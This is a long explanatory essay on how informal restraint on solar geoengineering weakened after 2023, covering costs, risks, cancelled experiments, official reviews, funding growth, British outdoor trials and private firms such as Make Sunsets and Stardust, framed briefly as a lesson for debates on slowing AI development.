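# The Weakening of Restraint on Solar Geoengineering Since 2023 and Its Lessons for AI

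## What held solar geoengineering back before 2023

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. Reflecting roughly one percent of incoming sunlight back to space would offset part of the warming caused by greenhouse gases, but it would leave those gases in the air. Two methods dominate the research. Stratospheric aerosol injection would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, about 18 to 25 km above the ground. Marine cloud brightening would spray sea salt into low ocean clouds so that they reflect more light. No country has deployed either method, meaning used it on a scale meant to change regional or global temperature.

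Reflecting more sunlight was the only response to warming from carbon dioxide considered in a 1965 report to the US president. Until 2023, the main restraint on solar geoengineering was an informal moratorium, a halt that rests on norms, funding decisions and non-binding statements, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Since then, some governments, donors and investors have loosened that restraint, while other governments have written bans. The history matters to people who want an AI slowdown (any agreed or imposed limit on how fast companies develop the most capable AI systems) because people mostly left solar geoengineering alone even though it was tempting.

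### How stratospheric aerosol injection would work

The usual proposal uses sulfur dioxide, a gas that large volcanoes emit. *Solar Geoengineering* (Parson and Keith, 2024), a review by a law professor and a physicist who both favour more research, describes how it would work. Aircraft would release the gas at an altitude of about 20 km. Over roughly a month, it would oxidise and combine with water to form fine droplets of sulfuric acid. Droplets of the right size scatter some sunlight back to space, so the planet absorbs less energy and cools. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had the same effect, and *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) puts the cooling over the following year at 0.2 to 0.6°C.

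Sulfuric acid droplets last a few days near the ground but more than a year and a half at 20 km, so the same cooling takes about a hundredth of the material at that height. Powders such as calcite or alumina might do less damage than the acid, but nobody yet knows how to spread them in the stratosphere without the particles clumping.

A year and a half is short compared with the centuries that much carbon dioxide stays in the air, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as anyone wanted the cooling. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's national science academy, puts the possible duration at many decades or even centuries. Nobody could know the duration at the start, because it depends on how fast emissions fall and how sensitive the climate turns out to be.

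### Why one country might be tempted

Cutting emissions costs the country that does it and benefits everybody, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. Stratospheric aerosol injection presents the opposite problem, because one large state could pay for the whole programme without its neighbours' agreement. Published estimates of the cost are low.

In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years*, Smith and Wagner (2018) estimated an average cost of about $2.25 billion a year, or about $1,500 for each ton delivered. They assumed a programme that starts fifteen years after their study, flies to about 20 km, and halves the further growth in the heat that human activity traps. They found that no existing aircraft could do the job even with extensive modification, so they priced a new high-altitude tanker. The programme would make about 4,000 flights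 in the first year and add another 4,000 each year, reaching about 60,000 in the fifteenth.

Smith's later paper, *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100*, estimated a cost of about $18 billion a year, in 2020 dollars, for each degree Celsius of warming avoided, using three successive generations of new tankers. Parson and Keith estimate that stopping further warming after 2030, in a world with moderately low emissions, would cost a few billion dollars a year at first and around $10 billion a year by 2050, which is under 0.1% of world output. Flying higher would raise these costs. According to Physics World, Smith and colleagues found that lifting a tonne to 25 km costs at least three times as much as lifting it to 20 km.

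These figures cover only the direct costs of getting material into the stratosphere. They leave out compensation for any damage and whatever other states might do in response. Parson and Keith think that geopolitics and technical capability would limit a lone actor more than money would. People who speculate about unilateral action (one country, company or group going ahead without the agreement of the others affected) often name India, since some projections show hot, low-latitude countries gaining most. But a cooling of 1°C would need one to two decades of aircraft development, which other governments would notice. Smith and Wagner likewise doubted that anyone could keep thousands of flights by airliner-sized aircraft secret. Many more actors, however, could start a programme a tenth the size or smaller within a few years, using existing aircraft.

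### The main risks

Rainfall is the hardest effect to predict. The Royal Society expects that solar geoengineering would reduce average rainfall worldwide, and by more than if lower greenhouse gas levels produced the same cooling. Injecting aerosols in only one hemisphere, or only near the equator, could shift tropical rains substantially, and climate models cannot reliably predict which regions would be worse off. Parson and Keith are more hopeful. In the studies they review, a modest programme balanced between the hemispheres worsens temperature or rainfall on less than 0.5% of the Earth's surface, and water availability on less than 2%. That result depends on the deployer behaving as the modellers assume, which nobody could guarantee if the deployer acted alone.

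Sulfuric acid droplets also speed up the destruction of ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light, and they heat the stratosphere, with effects that scientists understand poorly. If the flights ended suddenly, the climate would return within a decade or two to roughly where it would have been without them. After a long programme during which emissions kept rising, many decades of warming could then happen too quickly for ecosystems to adapt.

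The remaining worry is that a cheap way to mask warming would weaken the political pressure to cut emissions. This worry probably restrained the field more than any other. Droughts, ozone loss and sudden warming are dangers of deployment, but even a lecture or a model run might make politicians complacent, so this worry could hold back research long before anyone had anything to deploy.

### Publishing and funding

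Restraint worked at the stages of publishing, funding, outdoor experiments and deployment. This division draws on a case study by the research group AI Impacts. Different people could refuse at each stage, and they had different amounts to lose by refusing.

Editors, referees and scientists could decline to publish work on solar geoengineering. They lost a paper at most and avoided an argument with colleagues. Some work still appeared. Researchers proposed putting particles in the stratosphere in the early 1970s, a US National Academy of Sciences report included rough engineering costs in 1992, and the first climate-model experiment was published in 2000. But many climate scientists thought the subject was better left alone, and a 1996 paper suggesting that solar geoengineering could largely replace emissions cuts seemed to confirm their view.

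In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, wrote an essay arguing for research on solar geoengineering despite its environmental risks. He thought the world might need the option if other responses fell short, particularly because cleaning up sulfur pollution near the ground would remove its cooling effect and add to warming. Parson and Keith recount that some scientists opposed publication because they feared the public reaction. The essay came out anyway, and their reluctance had little effect after that, because a norm against publishing needs nearly everyone to follow it and a scientist of Crutzen's standing had not. Several assessments and conferences followed within a few years. By Poulin's count, one project comparing climate models, begun in 2011, has produced 170 peer-reviewed papers. Even so, Talati (2025) recalls in *The urgent need for research governance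 of solar geoengineering* that the subject stayed on the fringes of climate research for several years after the essay.

Scarce funding was one reason. Government agencies and foundations could easily refuse to fund the work because they had plenty of other climate research to support, and they never had to announce or defend a refusal. Parson and Keith cite an estimate that funders worldwide spent $95 million on solar geoengineering between 2008 and 2021, including some policy work. They put the scientific share at well under 0.1% of all climate research. The estimate omits research done without dedicated grants, so it understates the effort, but the true share was probably still very small. But any willing donor could get around this restraint by funding the work, as philanthropists did at Harvard.

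### Deployment and the 2010 decision

Before 2023, governments gave up nothing by refusing to deploy solar geoengineering, because none of them had the aircraft to do it. Nobody had yet tested restraint at the point of deployment, the stage that the best-known international text addresses.

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, adopted decision X/33. Its wording, reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, is softer than its reputation. Paragraph 8 "invites Parties and other Governments" to "consider" guidance that includes ensuring "that no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" (item (w)). The restriction applies while the world lacks "science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms",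 and until the science is strong enough to support going ahead and governments have properly weighed the risks.

The parties exempted "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting". Such studies must be needed to gather specific data, and their environmental impact must be assessed beforehand. The text does not specify whether the open stratosphere can count as a controlled setting.

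Campaigners have often called this a de facto moratorium. Parson and Keith read it as a non-binding statement of concern, and the wording better supports their view, because an invitation to consider guidance creates no legal duty. The limited response from governments also supports their reading. When the treaty's secretariat asked governments what they had done to carry out item (w), Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia sent submissions. A later decision, available through the treaty database InforMEA, records that "very few Parties responded". The United States, home of the most ambitious experiment, signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it, so it is not a party and the invitation applies to it only as one of the "other Governments".

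### Two blocked experiments

More people had a chance to block outdoor experiments than any other kind of solar geoengineering work. Universities, research councils, launch companies and local residents could each stop an experiment, and doing so sacrificed no cooling because the experiments were too small to change the climate.

The first case was a British project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). In 2011 its researchers planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a hose to a balloon tethered a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk. Campaign groups objected, and the research council funding the project delayed the test. In May 2012 the project's leader cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by people connected with the project. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

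Harvard's project lasted much longer. Researchers proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014, under David Keith (Parson's co-author on the review) and the chemist Frank Keutsch. The Keutsch Group planned to send a balloon with airboat propellers to about 20 km and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, starting with calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone. The propellers' wake would mix it into a plume about a kilometre long and a hundred metres across. The balloon would then travel back through the plume at walking pace, measuring the particles, the chemistry of the air and the scattering of light. The team hoped to do this for more than 24 hours.

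The experiment was meant to improve the models. Calcium carbonate might destroy less ozone and heat the stratosphere less than sulfuric acid would, but it does not occur there naturally, so nobody knew how it would react. The experiment posed almost no physical hazard. If the team had tested sulfates instead, it would have released less than an airliner does in a minute of flight. The group also argued that the experiment was consistent with the 2010 decision because such a small release could not affect biodiversity.

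In 2019, five years into SCoPEx, Harvard set up an independent advisory committee to review the project's safety, finances, legality and public engagement. Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that outsiders saw it as an afterthought or, worse, as a way to justify the project.

The team planned a flight to test the balloon's steering, power and communications without releasing anything. It could not find an American launch for early summer 2021, so it turned to the Swedish Space Corporation, which flies research balloons from Kiruna in the far north, where the Indigenous Saami people live. In February 2021 the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee demanding that it cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering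 related test flights* objects that the technology carries risks of catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large.

At the end of March the committee recommended suspending the flight until the public in Sweden had been consulted, and the space corporation cancelled it. The corporation's statement, quoted in The Harvard Crimson, still described the project as a good fit with its mission. Withdrawing took the corporation out of an international controversy, and it lost only one summer flight.

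Better consultation might not have saved the experiment. In June 2021 the Saami Council drafted another letter on behalf of Indigenous groups. The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar geoengineering Not in our skies say Indigenous groups* quotes the letter's refusal to approve "legitimizing development towards solar geoengineering technology", there or in any other ecosystem. The groups objected to where the research leads, so showing how little limestone the experiment would release could not have answered them.

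The team considered moving the flight to the United States, but it never took place. The engagement in Sweden never happened either. In August 2023, the researchers told the committee that they had suspended work, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's official statement. The university announced the end of the project on March 18, 2024. Keutsch said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. SCoPEx would have been the first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024, *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*).

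In the Swedish episode, the team had published its plans and invited scrutiny, which gave opponents something to stop. Some researchers concluded that they should be less open. Bedsworth quotes one of the lead investigators: "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Outdoor experiments did return later, some with British government funding.

### The call for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed an international non-use agreement, which would turn these scattered refusals into declared policy. They argued that no existing institution could control solar geoengineering fairly on behalf of the whole world, and that talk of it gives governments an excuse to delay emissions cuts. According to Parson and Keith, the agreement would rule out deployment, public research funding, patents, outdoor experiments of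 any size, and discussion in international institutions.

The main reply was that this would stop useful research. Critics say that research might slide into deployment and that it should wait for strong global governance. Parson and Keith respond that if research itself is supposed to set off the harm, nobody can ever investigate whether the harm is real, and that demanding governance no one can define amounts to a ban. They add that keeping the world ignorant may make hasty or unilateral use more likely. Keith had a stake in the question after SCoPEx. The review concedes that nobody has authoritatively refuted the worry about a slide toward deployment, and accepts that research needs careful management because of it. The disagreement is over whether that worry justifies blocking an experiment the size of SCoPEx.

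## How government plans and research money weakened the restraint

The campaign for a non-use agreement wanted governments to stop funding research. Within eighteen months of its launch, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the White House had each published a document that presented research as worthwhile and left the question of deployment for later. Funding then grew quickly. The timing does not prove that the documents caused the growth, because universities, donors and companies were already becoming more interested. But a scientist applying for a grant in 2024 could cite UNEP and the White House in support.

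### Two official reviews in 2023

*One Atmosphere* (2023), a review written for UNEP by nine researchers from six countries, concluded that large-scale deployment in the near or medium term was "not currently warranted and would be unwise". The review added that this view might change if countries kept doing too little about climate change. UNEP published it with a note that it did not necessarily share the researchers' views.

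The panel wanted an international process for assessing the science, and it suggested that governments explore shared rules that treat indoor research, small outdoor experiments and deployment separately. It also proposed broader rules for the stratosphere, which might cover rocket launches. It suggested only norms and voluntary codes for modelling and laboratory work, to protect academic freedom. The members could not agree on whether outdoor experiments needed mandatory rules, because they judged the risks differently.

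The older disapproval had covered the whole subject. The panel firmly objected only to deployment, which left everything short of deployment open to argument.

In a statement accompanying the 2022 spending act, Congress asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a plan for solar geoengineering research. The resulting *Congressionally Mandated Research Plan and an Initial Research Governance Framework* (2023) argued that research would lead to better decisions and would prepare the United States in case somebody else deployed the technology first. It called for scientists to compare the risks of solar geoengineering with the risks of a warming world without it, since nobody can choose to have the preindustrial climate back. It considered outdoor experiments valuable alongside models and laboratory work, and it wanted the country to be able to detect a deployment, whether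 open or covert.

The office said that it was announcing no policy decision and did not endorse using the technology, and that the government was running no outdoor tests. The accompanying release, *Congressionally Mandated Report on Solar Radiation Modification* (2023), stated that there were "no plans underway to establish a comprehensive research program". Some readers still concluded that the administration had endorsed a new research programme, including Patrick (2023), who welcomed it in *White House Report Breaks New Ground on Possible Climate Intervention*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment.

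The plan seems never to have become a funded programme. *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026), an analysis by SRM360, a website that tracks the field, puts US government funding since 2007 at $26.5 million, including all known commitments. Only $397,000 of that is for 2026 onwards. Those sums are hardly enough for a coordinated effort across several agencies, although they may leave out some general climate research that also bears on the subject. By May 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives was asking the government's ocean and atmosphere agency to explain how it oversees solar geoengineering work, according to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates* (May 2026).

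### UNEP's harder line in 2026

On 12 May 2026 UNEP published its own position, in a working paper subtitled "Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution". In the summary of findings, which Renaud de Richter (2026) posted to a geoengineering mailing list, UNEP also says that the methods are not ready for deployment and criticises the modelling for relying on idealised assumptions. It remarks that "precaution does not mean paralysis" and still accepts research, as "a limited scientific inquiry" under global oversight.

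Several specialists thought the subtitle misdescribed the paper. SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* collected five responses. Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist in Ghana whose work the paper cites, said the wording conflates a lack of evidence to justify deployment with evidence against the technology ever working. Quagraine thinks the major assessments support only the first claim, and fears that African researchers will lose their case for funding if the public hears the second. Janos Pasztor, who used to run an initiative on governing the technology, objected that governments as well as scientists should judge viability. Josh Horton of the University of Chicago noted that the first page calls solar geoengineering unviable because it does not address the root cause of warming, although adaptation, which UNEP supports, does not address it either.

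Most of these critics work on research or its governance, so they had reason to object to the headline, but Quagraine's distinction is still a good one. The complaint that only the subtitle is at fault is weaker, because UNEP made the same statement its leading finding. Campaigners accepted the finding as stated. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* welcomed it and called it "unequivocal".

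### Who pays

SRM360 counts $267 million spent on solar geoengineering worldwide through 2025, and another $154 million that funders have publicly committed for 2026 and later. Spending in 2021–2025 was about eleven times the amount in 2011–2015, or a little over eight times after adjusting for inflation. The totals remain small compared with the roughly $15 billion that philanthropists gave to cutting emissions in 2024.

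| Source of money | Through 2025 | Committed from 2026 | Largest contributors, spent and committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | $102 million | $101 million | Quadrature Climate Foundation and Simons Foundation, $50 million each |
| Governments | $87.5 million | about $53 million | Britain, $64.2 million; United States, $26.5 million |
| Commercial investors | $77.5 million | none known | Investors in the company Stardust Solutions, $75 million |

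The best-known claim about recent growth is that funding rose almost three-fold in 2025. It comes from Chalmin (2026), who wrote *Geoengineering the stratosphere* for Geoengineering Monitor, a group that campaigns against the technology. Chalmin took the figures up to 2024 from the German Federal Environment Agency and added those for 2025. Niesen and Oomen warn in the agency's factsheet, *The Research & Funding Landscape of Solar Radiation Modification (SRM)*, that concrete data on the recent expansion is limited.

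Those additions come to about €127 million, which implies a 2024 total somewhat above €42 million. Nearly all of the €127 million comes from three entries:

- €62.5 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative science
- €50.4 million from Stardust's investors
- €11.6 million from Britain's Natural Environment Research Council, for a modelling programme with no field experiments

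The two British entries are multi-year awards, but Chalmin counts their full value in 2025. If ARIA's money were spread over three years and the research council's over its five, the 2025 total would fall to about €76 million, less than double the implied 2024 figure. The comparison is still rough, because the 2024 figure may also include multi-year awards. The 2025 list also contains no donor money.

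The tripling fairly describes the awards announced in 2025, but it is a poor guide to what researchers spent that year. Chalmin attributes the "vast majority" of the increase to public funding, but public bodies supplied only about 60% of the 2025 entries, and Stardust's investors the rest. SRM360 attributes the 2025 surge to Stardust.

Other counts also show a steep rise. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026), which is close to Germany's Green party, traced payments between organisations and found that they rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025. More than half of the payments it found had no published value, and it thinks the real amounts are at least three to four times higher.

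### The donors and the groups they support

The two largest donors made their money in hedge funds. In 2024 the Simons Foundation awarded 14 grants worth up to $10 million a year until 2029, many of them for laboratory work on alternatives to sulfuric acid, including crushed diamond. The Quadrature Climate Foundation announced €37 million in funding over three years. It gave $5 million to a University of Chicago group that is studying, among other things, which aircraft could carry the material. Chalmin points out that the hedge fund behind Quadrature holds shares in fossil fuel companies. SRM360 looked for evidence that fossil fuel interests were paying for solar geoengineering and found none.

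Donors also pay for most of the research in poorer countries, through a British charity, the Degrees Initiative, which supports 35 teams. Chalmin examined 54 modelling studies funded by the charity and found that none used a low-emissions scenario. Half of those that modelled deployment used only the worst case, in which emissions keep climbing. Cooling looks more useful in a hotter world, so this choice could make the technology look better than it should, even if nobody intended that. More than 99% of all funding still comes from richer countries, and 97% goes to them.

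Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, now helps to organise the field as well as fund it. In *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026) describe how its programme Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC) grew from diagrams on napkins into a portfolio of research programmes in a little over two years. One of them, the Arctic Stabilization Initiative, has raised $6.5 million, according to ARC. ARC also helps to fund Reflective, a research organisation whose stated mission is to "radically" speed up work on stratospheric aerosol injection. David Keith, who worked on the cancelled Harvard experiment, sits on Reflective's scientific advisory board.

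Reflective published the most detailed plan for the field in September 2026. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, describes 45 research activities that would take at least ten years and cost at least $370 million, which is more than everyone had spent on solar geoengineering up to 2025. The plan borrows its structure from drug trials:

- **Phase 0**, the present stage, consists of models, laboratory work and existing observations.
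- **Phase 1** would release about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide in small outdoor experiments, to measure how the particles form and grow.
- **Phase 2** would be a larger and longer release, to follow how winds carry the particles around the globe.
- **Phase 3** would be "monitored cooling", a slow increase that operators could pause or reverse.

The case for outdoor experiments rests on uncertainty about how much cooling a given amount of sulfur would produce. Climate models' estimates differ by about a factor of two, and around 40% of that difference comes from how particles form and grow. Reflective estimates that Phase 1 could reduce the uncertainty by about a quarter, and that the reduction could reach two-thirds by the end of Phase 2. Each later phase would begin only if the evidence met criteria agreed in advance; otherwise, the work would stop or be repeated. Reflective leaves it to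 unnamed independent parties to set those criteria and choose who applies them.

### Britain's outdoor experiments

ARIA is the main government funder willing to pay for outdoor work. Published figures for its Exploring Climate Cooling programme differ slightly, mostly because of rounding and scope. *Exploring Climate Cooling* (Symes, 2026) confirms the agency's own figures of £56.8 million and 22 projects. SRM360 counts less because ARIA has not allocated the whole budget and some of it pays for work that SRM360 does not class as solar geoengineering. Most of the projects take place entirely on computers, in laboratories or in meetings. One team in the Philippines is running focus groups with people who live below active volcanoes to learn how eruptions change local weather and daily life.

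Five projects include outdoor experiments. ARIA (2026) described them in a letter to a member of the public who had complained about spraying overhead:

- **Sea ice.** A team led by the University of Cambridge pumps seawater onto Arctic ice in winter, at two sites in Canada, to see whether the thicker ice melts more slowly in summer.
- **Sea spray, two projects.** Teams in Britain and Australia would spray seawater towards clouds and measure the change in brightness. The effect should vanish within 24 hours and be too faint to see.
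- **Electric charge.** A further project would test whether charging cloud droplets changes how much light they reflect.
- **Mineral dust.** Balloons or drones would carry milligrams of dust into the stratosphere over Britain or the United States and bring all of it back, so that scientists can study how it ages there.

Only the two spray projects would put any material into the air, and that material is seawater. The dust experiment is more cautious than the one Harvard abandoned, which would have released particles.

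Each team must pass several stages before it can begin its experiment. It first settles the technical design and looks for possible sites, contacting landowners and local authorities early. Once it has a provisional site, it consults residents in person and lets them help shape parts of the experiment. Independent assessors then publish a review of the environmental and legal issues, and residents can ask for changes. An oversight committee examines the whole plan, and ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision. The agency withholds money for outdoor work until it has reviewed the specific plans.

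These rules address the lack of consultation that stopped the Swedish flight, but they only require that residents be heard and don't give them a veto. Parliament also exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, although it answers requests under separate environmental information rules.

Very little had happened outdoors by the spring of 2026. In March ARIA reported that only the sea-ice project had begun, and SRM360 does not count sea-ice thickening as solar geoengineering. In April Symes, who directs the programme, wrote that the Australian team would continue its earlier work on the Great Barrier Reef, with more outdoor experiments planned for the coming years. The other three projects were still being designed, and none had a confirmed site in Britain. ARIA has mattered so far because it shows that a government is willing to pay for such experiments and defend them in public.

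### The Reykjavík summit

By autumn 2026 the field was confident enough to hold a large meeting of its own. ARC hosted the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit in Reykjavík on 12 and 13 October, and several donors sponsored it, according to ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit*. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people from six continents attended. The organisers hoped to increase the field's money and people "by orders of magnitude" by 2035, according to SRM360's listing, *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*. ARC's director, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap that the existing approach to climate change had failed and that Donald Trump's second election was "such a nail in the coffin".

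The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a non-profit that works on fair governance of the technology, co-hosted a session there. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati call the momentum "both promising and concerning". They report that some participants pushed to move faster with fewer constraints, and that few people from poorer or climate-vulnerable countries attended, even though the organisers had offered to pay for travel. The available governance tools are mostly voluntary. One example is a platform that AGU (2026), an American scientific society, announced in February with several partners to help research institutions show how they make decisions and manage risks.

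### Does research make deployment likelier?

The people in Reykjavík and the campaigners for non-use disagree most about where research leads. According to UNEP's 2023 panel, supporters of outdoor experiments hope to discover harmful effects early and to know how to respond if a rogue actor deploys the technology. Opponents fear that experiments make deployment more likely and that a few rich countries will decide for everyone else. Symes accepts that research carries some risk but thinks ignorance carries more, because current policies point to at least 2.8°C of warming and a panicked government might deploy something nobody understands. Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher who responded to UNEP's 2026 paper, similarly warns that Africa could face decisions about its own climate without the knowledge to contest them.

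The difference in scale between testing and deployment supports the researchers' case. UNEP's panel estimated that cooling the planet by 1°C would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide every year. Reflective's first outdoor phase would release about 10 tonnes in total, roughly a millionth of that annual amount. Nobody could move from testing to deployment by accident, because deployment needs a new fleet of aircraft.

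However, research tends to create demand for larger research. A 2025 workshop held by two European Space Agency projects concluded that small field experiments might eventually become necessary. ARIA is paying Cornell University £0.5 million to work out how large a sulfur dioxide release would have to be for scientists to learn anything useful from it. The project's title describes this work as a first step towards a large outdoor experiment. This progression is milder than the one opponents usually describe, since it runs from models to bigger tests and no government has moved towards deployment. But it might continue because, as the 2023 panel warned, the full benefits and risks may stay unknown until somebody deploys the technology.

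Reflective's checkpoints are meant to prevent such a slide, but the last one is their weak point. It covers monitored cooling, which would ordinarily count as deployment, so whoever judges that checkpoint would in effect decide for the whole world whether to start. UNEP's panel asked governments in 2023 to explore rules for that decision, but three years later no international body had the authority to make it.

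## Private companies, and the bans and refusals that followed

Harvard's balloon experiment ended because its scientists depended on a university, an advisory committee and a launch company, any of which could refuse. A private company needs fewer permissions. It can raise money from investors, hire its own scientists and keep its results private. Make Sunsets tried this approach using weather balloons, and Stardust Solutions, which has $75 million in venture capital, is trying it now.

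### Make Sunsets

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide. The balloons had no instruments, so Iseman could not tell whether the gas had reached the stratosphere. As Chalmin recounts, neither the Mexican government nor local communities had consented. Once the flights became public, the government announced that it would ban further flights. It argued that solar geoengineering does nothing to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and that its effects on health, communities and the environment would be unequal. Iseman's company moved its launches to the United States.

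Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits", which at first cost $10 each. A credit pays for one gram of sulfur dioxide, and the company claims that a gram offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. Even if the claim were right, the carbon dioxide would still be in the atmosphere the next year, and the buyer would need another credit.

The company seems to greatly underestimate the cost of offsetting warming on a larger scale. According to Chalmin, it says it could offset "this year's new warming" with $7 million of sulfur dioxide and $23 million of deployment costs. The world is warming by about a quarter of a degree per decade, or 0.025°C a year. At Wake Smith's estimate of $18 billion a year for each degree, offsetting one year's warming would cost around $450 million, fifteen times the company's total of $30 million.

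The flights released only a few grams of gas, which cannot change the climate, but they showed how easily someone could act without asking permission. American law requires people who modify the weather to report it to the government's ocean and atmosphere agency, a much lighter requirement than getting a permit. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency requested information from the company. SimpliFlying's *The high-stakes gamble of solar radiation management* describes this as an investigation. That November the company received the first US patent for stratospheric cooling, according to a headline in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (November'2025)* (Lockley, 2025).

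### What Stardust is building

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust in 2023. Yanai Yedvab, the chief executive, used to be deputy chief scientist of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. Amyad Spector also came from government research, and Eli Waxman is an astrophysicist at the Weizmann Institute. Stardust is a Delaware company with a laboratory in Ness Ziona, Israel, and about 25 employees.

Its first $15 million came mainly from Awz Ventures, a Canadian-Israeli firm, and SolarEdge, which makes solar power equipment. In October 2025 it raised another $60 million in a round led by Lowercarbon Capital, the climate fund of the American investor Chris Sacca. The holding company of Italy's Agnelli family also took part.

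Stardust wants governments as its customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). It says it will not deploy anything on its own, and it hopes to have a complete system ready to offer by about 2030. It has hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby in Washington, and it takes advice on governance from WestExec Advisors, a consultancy founded by former US officials.

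Stardust kept its particles secret for its first three years. In May 2026 it published two white papers and six preprints, some written with university scientists. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* summarises the designs. One particle is amorphous silica, a common food additive, with a water-repellent coating to prevent clumping. The other has a silica shell around a calcium carbonate core. Both are about half a micron across, and aircraft would release them at about 18 km. Stardust says the first could reflect up to 1% of incoming sunlight, and that operators could use the second at higher concentrations to reflect more.

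Silica's main attraction is that it might spare the ozone layer. Sulfuric acid droplets give chlorine compounds a surface on which to react, and the products destroy ozone. Stardust's scientists measured how much their silica takes up of several gases involved, including hydrogen chloride and nitric acid, and found very little. They also showed that jets of air can break the powder into particles of about 300 nanometres, which partly solves the clumping problem. But heating is another risk, and a separate modelling preprint by Lederer and colleagues found that silica heats the stratosphere more than calcite does.

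The company estimates that about 10 million tons of particles, released over several years, would cool the planet by 1.5°C, and that the first phases would cost about $10 billion. It has so far raised less than 1% of that amount.

### Its own rules, and the missing tests

In April 2026 Stardust issued a voluntary code of conduct and a white paper on safety. The company promised to limit itself to research, to prevent environmental harm during tests, and to publish all its data, including negative findings, once scientists had validated them. It also said that any deployment must be based on an international decision, and it expects governments to write rules resembling the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Nobody outside the company can enforce these promises. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) notes that researchers interviewed by The Atlantic complained about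 limited transparency and the company's undisclosed particles. Stardust partly addressed that complaint a month later by publishing the designs.

Yedvab had planned to start airborne tests that April. An aircraft would fly at about 18 km, draw in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it on board, without releasing them. The tests probably did not start on schedule. The April documents still planned them for some time in 2026, and the experiments published in May took place on the ground. In mid-October the Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026), a short item in a Philippine newspaper, called the technology untested. That item is weak evidence by itself, but no report of a flight had appeared by early December either.

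### The argument over a profit-making company

Stardust's defenders argue that governments cannot make a sensible decision about a technology nobody has properly engineered. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, says that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools any decision would need. (A D. Kushnir is also a co-author of one of the Stardust papers.) That paper proposes putting an identifiable signature into each batch, so that inspectors could trace particles to whoever released them, and a way to measure directly how much sunlight a layer of particles reflects. If both worked, a treaty on solar geoengineering would be easier to verify.

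Many of the critics support research. Holly Buck of the University at Buffalo argues that the profit motive deepens public distrust and damages legitimate work. Duncan McLaren, who has proposed an agreement against deployment, compares Stardust's methods to secretive defence procurement, which leaves the public out. David Keith titled his essay on the company "Stardust is tackling the wrong problem with the wrong structure". Janos Pasztor, whom Stardust hired as a governance adviser, later warned that weak rules could let a billionaire with close ties to a government, particularly the American one, start cooling the planet without international discussion.

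The objection to profit holds even if everyone at Stardust is honest. University scientists can conclude that nobody should use this technology and still have successful careers, but Stardust's investors need a government to buy it. Stardust has promised to leave deployment to governments, which keeps one important restraint in place, but the company is also paying lobbyists to talk to the most likely buyer.

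### How far a rogue actor could get

People who worry about unilateral action sometimes imagine a lone billionaire, whom SRM360 calls a "Greenfinger", after the Bond villain Goldfinger. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) tested this idea against a demanding case, a rapid, uninterrupted programme that lowers global temperature by 1°C by mid-century. They found that it would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft and that only ten states could build and run such a fleet. Of those ten, only the United States and China could keep going against strong opposition from other countries.

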